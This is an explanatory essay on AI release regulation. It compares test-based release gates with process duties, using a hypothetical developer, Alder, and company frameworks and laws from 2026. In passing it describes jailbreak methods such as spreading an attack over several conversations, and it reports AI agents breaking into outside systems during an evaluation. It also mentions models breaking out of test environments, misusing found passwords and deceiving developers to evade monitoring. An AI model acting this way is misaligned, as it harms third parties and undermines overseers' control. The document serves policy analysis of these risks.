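# Safety tests as a condition of AI release, compared with duties to follow a safety process

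## Requiring a result and requiring an effort

Governments have begun to regulate how companies release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most of these rules take one of two forms. Under a release gate, a company may not deploy a model until it has shown specified test results or safeguards. Under a process duty, the company must carry out, document and disclose safety work, but may then deploy the model whatever the tests show. The two are easy to confuse because both usually involve the same tests.

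An imaginary developer, Alder, is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Security teams want it to defend their own systems, and criminals would want it too. Alder's staff test the model on 40 practice networks that resemble those of ordinary companies, and it breaks into 22 of them without human help. Alder then adds safeguards. The model refuses requests that look like attacks, and a second program watches for customers who get around the refusals. Testers try 500 times to get help with an attack, and the safeguards stop 485 of those attempts, or 97 percent.

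Suppose the law sets a gate at 99 percent for any model this capable. Alder then cannot launch. It has to improve the safeguards and test again, and it loses sales for as long as that takes.

Suppose instead that the law imposes a process duty. Alder must publish a safety framework, which lists the risks Alder tests for and what it will do about them. It must run the tests the framework describes, publish the results in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), keep records for an auditor and tell the government about serious incidents. If it does all this, it can launch with safeguards that stop 97 percent of attempts. It breaks the law only if it skips any of this work or misreports it.

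### Means, outcomes and plans

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied American rules on food, chemical plants and pollution, and classified regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. The government can regulate the means, by requiring a particular technology or procedure. It can regulate the outcome, by setting a level of performance and letting firms choose how to reach it. Or it can intervene at the planning stage, by requiring firms to study their own hazards and write their own rules for controlling them. They call this third approach management-based regulation.

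A rule about means might require Alder to check the identity of every customer who uses the model's security features. The 99 percent requirement is a rule about outcomes, as are release gates in general. Process duties and many transparency rules fall under management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer treat mandatory disclosure as a basic form of such regulation when its purpose is to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm may do.

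A gate is an outcome rule only in a qualified sense, because it uses a test score as a stand-in for the outcome that matters to the public. That outcome is the number of successful attacks that Alder's model makes possible, which nobody can count before release. Coglianese and Lazer allow for stand-ins, provided that the regulator can measure them cheaply and that they track the real outcome closely. The weak point of every gate is that AI safety tests may not track real harm that closely. Other industries have had this problem too. For example, some diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

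Coglianese and Lazer also explain when each kind of rule works. Rules about means suit an industry where firms operate alike and the technology is stable. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but their methods change so fast that a required technique could be obsolete before the regulator finished writing the rule. Outcome rules suit an industry whose outcomes are easy to measure. Coglianese and Lazer find a strong theoretical case for making firms plan when the regulator can neither specify the right technique nor measure the result. That is a fair description of frontier AI, and their case is probably the best general argument for process duties.

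But it requires a regulator that can tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 General Accounting Office report, which found that the US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its authority, but that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' food-safety plans.

It also matters whether the firm must carry out its plan. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry the plans out. The state was counting on firms to find savings they would want anyway, and in one survey about 80 percent of facilities reported going ahead with some of their projects. Meat processors must carry out their plans, because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant and a careless firm therefore escapes much of the consequences. Alder could escape them in the same way,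 since a hospital whose records are stolen may never learn which model the thief used. Alder therefore has less reason than it should to act on an expensive plan.

A duty to follow one's own plan can also produce something close to a gate. If Alder promises in its framework not to launch below 99 percent, and the law binds Alder to that framework, a result of 97 percent stops the launch. But Alder chose the threshold and can change it unless the law prevents it from doing so.

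A licence can depend on either a result or an effort. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes methods of regulation partly by what draws a penalty. An outcome rule penalises missing the outcome, a management rule penalises failing to produce or follow the plan, and licensing penalises operating without permission. The authority might give that permission after testing a product or after looking at a plan for managing its risks, so knowing that Alder needs a licence does not settle which kind of rule it faces. If the regulator licenses anyone with an adequate plan, the 97 percent would not prevent Alder from getting a licence.

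The precision of a rule also doesn't determine whether it requires a result or an effort. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts broad principles for frontier AI, such as that systems "should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as that developers must evaluate systems for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The principle is vague but concerns a result, while the more precise rule concerns an effort, since a developer can follow the protocol exactly, find that a system has dangerous capabilities and still have complied.

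### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, as Alder's trial on the 40 practice networks does. Testers often use a version of the model with its refusals reduced or removed, because they want to know what an attacker could do with it if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. A high score indicates dangerous ability, but it need not rule out a release, since the usual response to a model that crosses a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability) is to require stronger safeguards.

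Safeguard tests measure whether those protections hold, so a high score is good. Most of these tests attack the protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published frameworks, quotes one that lists adversarial prompting, jailbreak attempts (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals) and red teaming (in which testers play the attacker). The paper gave that developer only 25 percent for proof that its safeguards were sufficient. The developer's framework set out a way of providing proof only for models it was not considering for outside release, which are the models the fewest people could misuse.

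The right safeguard test also depends on the form of the release. Alder plans to keep the model on its own computers and sell access. If it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone could retrain the model to remove the refusals. For that kind of release, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats whether the safeguards survive hostile retraining as the test that matters. Alder's 97 percent figure came from people typing prompts, so it would be almost no evidence that the safeguards could survive retraining.

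Testers also need to watch what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, which neither sort of test covers. They might give Alder's model a routine maintenance job in a simulated company, leave an administrator's password where the model will come across it, and count the runs in which the model uses the password without permission. A high count, like a high capability score, is bad news. The capability evaluation showed that the model can break into systems, and this one would show that it sometimes does so unasked. The concern had reached Congress by late 2026. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

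A statute that only required models to "pass safety tests" would therefore be almost meaningless. Legislators have to name the test and say whether a high or low score counts as safe. They also have to consider how hard the testers try, because low effort makes a model look safer both on capability evaluations, where testers get less out of the model, and on safeguard tests, where they find fewer ways around its protections.

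### A duty to test and a duty to pass

In debates about AI law, people often conflate what a developer has to show, who decides whether it has done so, and what happens if it has not. A proposal can have strict rules on one of these and no meaningful rules on another.

The centrepiece of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law is a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. CAISI could not block the launch, and if it missed a deadline the developer could ship without waiting for the result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which reviews the proposal provision by provision, still calls this arrangement a gate, one that binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. That is generous, because more staff would ensure only that CAISI finished testing Alder's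 model on time, and Alder could then launch whether the result was 97 percent or 57. A test requirement is a gate only if the developer has to pass, and a duty to run a test or submit to one is a process duty. Anthropic's proposal (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's, set out several ways in which government might block an unsafe model.

A test without a pass mark can still help. Alder might be reluctant to launch a week after a federal agency found its safeguards inadequate, and if it did launch, a court might later ask why. But these pressures come from customers and liability law, and their strength depends on how much of the result becomes public.

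Some rules require developers to justify a release as well as test the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European guidance that requires companies to give their reasons for deploying a model in a report on it. Alder would have to explain in writing why 97 percent is good enough, perhaps because it can identify and ban the accounts behind the other 3 percent. It might do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This remains a process duty, though a more demanding one, if Alder only has to file the argument, but it becomes a gate if a regulator has to accept the argument before launch.

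Heavy penalties do not turn a process duty into a gate. The July version of the Frontier Act carried fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). One of the duties those fines enforced was to publish a transparency report no later than the launch of a new model. Alder could avoid a fine for breaching that duty by publishing an accurate report of its 97 percent. A power to shut a model down is not a gate either. Under a House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to switch off a model in certain emergencies. Alder could still launch without passing a test, and the department could intervene only once such an emergency had begun.

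Even writers who favour gates use the word loosely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a phase of "release gate regulation" that begins with companies sharing the results of their own tests. This would become a gate in the sense used here only later, when regulators began deciding whether to authorise a deployment. The proposal is clearer about what happens when a model fails. The regulator would not have to ban the model and could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training, so Alder, with its 97 percent, would probably have to delay the release and fix the model.

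### The choice in 2026

The laws in force mostly require effort. Under the EU's AI Act, as summarised by Schuett and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the best-known American state law on frontier models, also mainly imposes process duties. Federal proposals in the US, however, have moved towards conditions on release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and models would have to meet federal safety standards, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any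 advanced model's release. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would not set binding federal standards, which leaves open what a developer would have to show to be sure of avoiding a block.

Senators had tried to combine the two approaches in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is a requirement of effort. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the same talks covered a power to block certain releases, and that companies could challenge a block in court. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

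Meanwhile, the executive branch had begun to act as a gatekeeper without waiting for Congress. Khan notes that the June executive order on AI security relied on voluntary clearance. Yet when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 that summer, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, the broad launch went ahead only after the administration approved it in July.

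## How a test-based release gate works

In July 2026, the administration approved OpenAI's broad launch of GPT-5.6 under a release gate whose conditions nobody had published. The people who write a gate into a law or company framework must set its conditions before anyone tests a model: which models and dangers it covers, how much ability is too much, and who rules on the evidence.

### From coverage to verdict

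Legislators often define the models a gate covers by the computing power used to train them, because a developer knows that figure before running any safety tests. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead defines its "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. That ability is a closer guide to danger, but someone has to test a model before its developer knows whether the order applies.

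The choice of dangers can decide the outcome by itself. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for the automation of research. None covers cyberattack. Alder's model, whose one unusual skill is breaking into networks, would therefore cross no threshold, however many of the 40 practice networks it broke into. Anthropic does put safeguards on the hacking abilities of its own models, but the four thresholds don't trigger those safeguards.

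OpenAI does have a threshold for cyberattack, and it takes the form of a description rather than a score. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

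Alder's result of 22 out of 40 would not show whether its model meets either condition, because the practice networks resemble those of ordinary companies. Testers would have to try the model on harder targets. A law could avoid this problem by setting the threshold at, say, ten of the 40 practice networks. Anyone could then check whether a model had reached the threshold, but the reliability of the result would depend on the quality of the practice networks.

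OpenAI's testing of Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, shows how testers get from scores to a description. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got full marks, but the testers distrusted the result because its training data probably included some of these flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in using a different one it recalled. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

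Experts then had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser. Astra found new ones and chained them so that opening a single file let it escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI based its verdict on all of this evidence rather than on a single score.

The rule also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It tightened its controls at once and confirmed the finding only on 1 September. If its rule had required proof of danger first, Astra could have gone without the extra controls for more than three weeks.

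Once a model crosses the threshold, stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the lower "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. Whether safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgment. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework sets no minimum score for these tests. Astra's score also can't be compared directly with Alder's 97 percent, which covers the whole system. Astra's covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI runs further programs behind the model to catch what it fails to refuse.

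A model that fails at a gate is rarely banned permanently, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards and test again, or ask to release the model to fewer people. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on the safeguards. At launch, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. A law that allows only a full launch or none would rule out this kind of limited release, which may be the best way to get a model like Alder's to the security teams that need it.

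### Two ways through

A developer can pass a gate by showing either that its model lacks the dangerous ability or that the model has the ability and the safeguards hold.

Suppose the law sets the capability threshold at ten of the 40 practice networks and requires any model above it to have safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempted attacks. Alder also has a smaller, cheaper model that breaks into only three networks, so Alder can launch that one with ordinary safeguards. The main model breaks into 22. Alder could launch it with ordinary safeguards only by training the skill out of it, and then the security teams would have no reason to buy it.

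So Alder has to rely on its safeguards. They stopped 485 of 500 attempts and needed to stop 495. Going through the 15 failures, Alder's staff find that most of the successful testers had spread an attack over several conversations, each of which looked harmless. They change the monitoring program so that it reads a customer's conversations together. In the next round the safeguards stop 496 attempts, or 99.2 percent, and Alder may launch. (A sample of 500 gives only an estimate of how the safeguards will do against real attackers.)

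The evidence can mislead in different ways on the two routes. If Alder's testers miss what the smaller model can do, it will go out with only ordinary safeguards. On the safeguard route, everyone already accepts that the model is dangerous, and the risk is that real criminals will be more inventive than the testers.

OpenAI used both routes to release Astra. The model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, and OpenAI relied on safeguards there. In biology, OpenAI argued that the model fell short of the Critical level. Its testers used several prediction tasks built on laboratory data, and for most of them they also ran a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. One task was to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The better of the two versions scored 0.45, below the 0.75 that would have suggested Critical ability. Astra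 came closer when predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

These marks are much less definite than Alder's ten networks. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says that some were difficult to set. For three of the four tasks, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are stand-ins for weapons work, chosen partly because they are safer to study. Although Astra fell short of Critical, it scored 48 percent on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting in biology, well above the 36 percent that marked the 80th percentile among specialists with doctorates.

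### How three companies' gates compare

OpenAI's is the most recognisable gate of the three, because the company may not release a model above a threshold until someone has accepted its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic once had a comparable rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

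The treatment of biological weapons shows the difference most clearly. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic has committed to keeping its existing protections for models that reach this threshold, including programs that screen conversations, vetting for users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It expects these protections to meet its industry-wide standard too.

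A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists able to design a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not cause such harm by using or stealing the model. It commits itself to a good deal less, promising to apply protections at least as strong as the current ones to a wider range of uses and to work with policymakers on detecting such threats.

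Anthropic's policy sets an unusually specific threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. The policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay only for models at this level, and only in two cases. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. If some competitors are careful and others are not, which is more likely, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, though the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" outside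 those two cases too.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a deployment goes ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic publishes its main risk assessments every three to six months rather than with each model, but it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For most releases, its policy therefore works more like a process duty than a gate.

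The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. It defines "critical capability levels", and a model reaches the one for cyberattack if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches any of these levels, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

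Under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's rules, Alder could not launch until someone decided that 97 percent was good enough, but that person would work for Alder. None of the three companies publishes a pass mark for safeguards that an outsider could use to check the decision, and a company can revise a framework it finds inconvenient.

### Use inside the company

A gate at public release does not cover the months before it, when a company's own staff may already be using the model. Alder's engineers might use their new model to maintain the company's network long before customers can use it. The model would have access to real passwords, and quite possibly fewer safeguards than the version for sale.

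Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside party's systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, but they were not protecting outsiders from the company's own tests. In a later simulation of the same conditions, without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried to.

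OpenAI's framework already applied to some internal use, though unevenly. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, High ability in biology required safeguards against misuse only for external release. High ability in cybersecurity probably also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when the company used it internally on a large scale. High ability in AI research required only measures to keep the model secure. The commentary noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

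OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models in the summer of 2026, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company isolated the computers on which its models ran code and began monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools. If the monitoring raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, in effect a release gate for internal use.

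Under Anthropic's policy, review of internal use mostly happens after that use has begun. When the company determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next full report, it must also consider whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends safety cases to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

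Gates on internal deployment are harder for a regulator to enforce than gates on release. The regulator will notice if Alder starts selling a model, but it may never learn that Alder's engineers have been using one. A law that gates internal deployment therefore also needs inspectors or reporting duties.

### What the US government tests

CAISI, the federal testing body, had agreements with five leading developers by May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the newest three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from August 2024 and that CAISI had since renegotiated them. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards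 reduced or removed. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block the release of a model that performs badly.

The June executive order added a second channel, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified process to measure their cyberattack capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so the access period may end before the public launch. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

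Little is public about how this works in practice. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the threshold for coverage was classified and that the White House did not plan to publish the rest of the framework, although the order did not require the rest to be secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. It covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and during the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who uses it. Open models are exempt, so Alder could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, even though its safeguards are least likely to survive that form of release.

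Formally, a poor test result cannot stop a launch in the United States. But within a month of the order, the government restricted models from two companies without following the order's procedure in either case.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those users were. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The department had used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether those rules cover this order. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but never its weights or code, and the department's own earlier guidance held that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

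Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online by 1 July and that Anthropic had added a new program to screen for harmful requests. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the ban can hardly have been a penalty for failing its test.

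The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. The administration was still building its framework for testing such models at the time. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed government clearance before they could use the model.

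A developer in Alder's position would find it hard to plan a launch, because it could hand over its model, cooperate with every test and still not know whether 97 percent would satisfy the officials who might call the week before. The government has gained some power over releases, but no published standard makes its use of that power predictable or lets anyone else check it.

### Gates in law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to take part and give the department the information it requests, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that did both could deploy the model even after a bad result, so the requirement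 is not a test-based gate. The bill would also have the department draw up a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a pass mark, but Congress would have to enact it. The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before release.

China already has a release gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company must complete the filing before launch, and regulators may test the model themselves.

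In 2024, Chinese authorities issued a technical standard to support these rules, with numerical requirements of a kind that American and company gates lack. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

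Most of the risks in the standard concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could score well and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so the gate doesn't cover internal use. China's system shows that a government can run a numerical gate across a large industry, but it is much weaker evidence that this can be done for catastrophic risks. Judging whether an answer is politically acceptable is far easier than judging whether safeguards will hold against a determined attacker.

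### The case for gates

Perhaps the best argument for a gate that binds everyone comes from Anthropic's explanation for loosening its commitments. The company argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company then falls behind without making the world much safer. Under a legal gate, Alder's competitors would also have to reach 99 percent, so Alder would no longer lose customers to a rival that launched at 90. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

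A gate also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a process duty, Alder launches at 97 percent, and anyone who thinks that is too low has to make the case while the model is in use. A gate blocks the launch until Alder produces better evidence. This matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, which was OpenAI's position with Astra for most of August. The developer is also best able to resolve the doubt, since it has the model, the computers and the staff who know how to test it.

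Gates also let developers choose their methods. Alder could reach 99 percent by training the model to refuse more attacks, by improving its monitoring program or by checking who its customers are, and it could replace any of these with a better method later. Anthropic stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid".

A test-based gate also gives the public a yes-or-no result that it can understand. Few people can judge a long system card, but anyone can ask whether a model passed and, if it did not, why it is on sale. The public loses this benefit if the threshold is secret, as it is under the June order, or if the company judges its own test results.

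All of this assumes that the test is good, and even a good test can lead to safeguards that block legitimate work. Anthropic's new safeguards on Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. Alder could probably reach 99 percent by refusing almost everything that mentioned a password, but its model would then be useless to the security teams that wanted it, and criminals would look for another model. A gate for dangerous abilities should therefore adopt China's ceiling on wrongful refusals, and test whether defenders can still use the model as well as whether attackers are blocked.

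## How a process duty works

Under a process duty, a regulator can punish Alder mainly for missing, late or false documents and for breaking promises made in its documents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for American laws of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as the third to use the same core template, after California's and New York's. The full duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose Alder is one of them.

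### From the framework to the audit

Alder starts by writing a safety framework and publishing it on its website. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the security of the model's weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Alder breaks the law if it publishes no framework or leaves a subject out. But the statute sets no thresholds of its own and only requires Alder to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a few generalities might be enough to comply. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which should make a vague plan easier to challenge.

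Alder must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for any promise it breaks, such as one not to launch below 99 percent. Alder has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could lower that threshold to 95 percent on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. A court might object that an unpublished change doesn't count, since the statute also requires Alder to publish the framework it follows. Most of the evidence on whether Alder kept its promises is in internal records, which the attorney general has little reason to ask for unless something has already gone wrong.

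The risk assessments come next, and the statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
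- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The most obvious danger from Alder's model is a criminal directing it during a break-in. That risk is arguably not on the list, because a human is overseeing the attack, so Alder could leave it out of its assessments and still comply. For risks on the list, Alder must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of its internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that Alder picks. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

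When Alder launches the model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent of any involvement by outside evaluators. Alder can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. It would break the law if it failed to publish the report or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and avoid false statements, but the penalties in this part of the statute apply only to large developers.

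After launch, Alder must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York and Illinois ordinarily allow 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If Alder's model broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, Alder would probably have nothing to report, provided nobody was hurt, the damage was modest and the model had not deceived Alder.

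An employee may know about a danger that never appears in these documents. SB 53 forbids Alder from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who tells the authorities that Alder's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if Alder has broken no rule. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, Alder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Alder must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and brief its directors on them every quarter.

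Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the tester who ran the 500 attempted attacks on Alder's safeguards, but not a sales engineer who hears about the results. California's general whistleblower law still protects the sales engineer who reports a violation of the act, but a launch can be dangerous without violating it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

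California and New York don't require anyone to audit Alder's compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An auditor could catch Alder skipping a test its framework promised. But Alder would pass the audit if it ran the test, got a bad result and launched anyway, as its framework allowed.

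### Whether a developer may release a model it knows is dangerous

Suppose Alder's staff conclude that the model, left to run by itself, could shut down hospitals across a region and kill more than 50 people. Alder publishes that conclusion in its system card. Senior managers weigh the risks against the benefits, as Alder's framework says they will, and decide to launch.

SB 53 would allow this. The framework must describe how Alder reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, but the act doesn't limit what Alder may decide. Alder could launch the model without violating the act if it admitted that the model isn't safe, though it would violate the act by calling it safe. The legislature seems to have known this, since it wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". Other laws still apply, so Alder could be sued or even prosecuted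 if people died.

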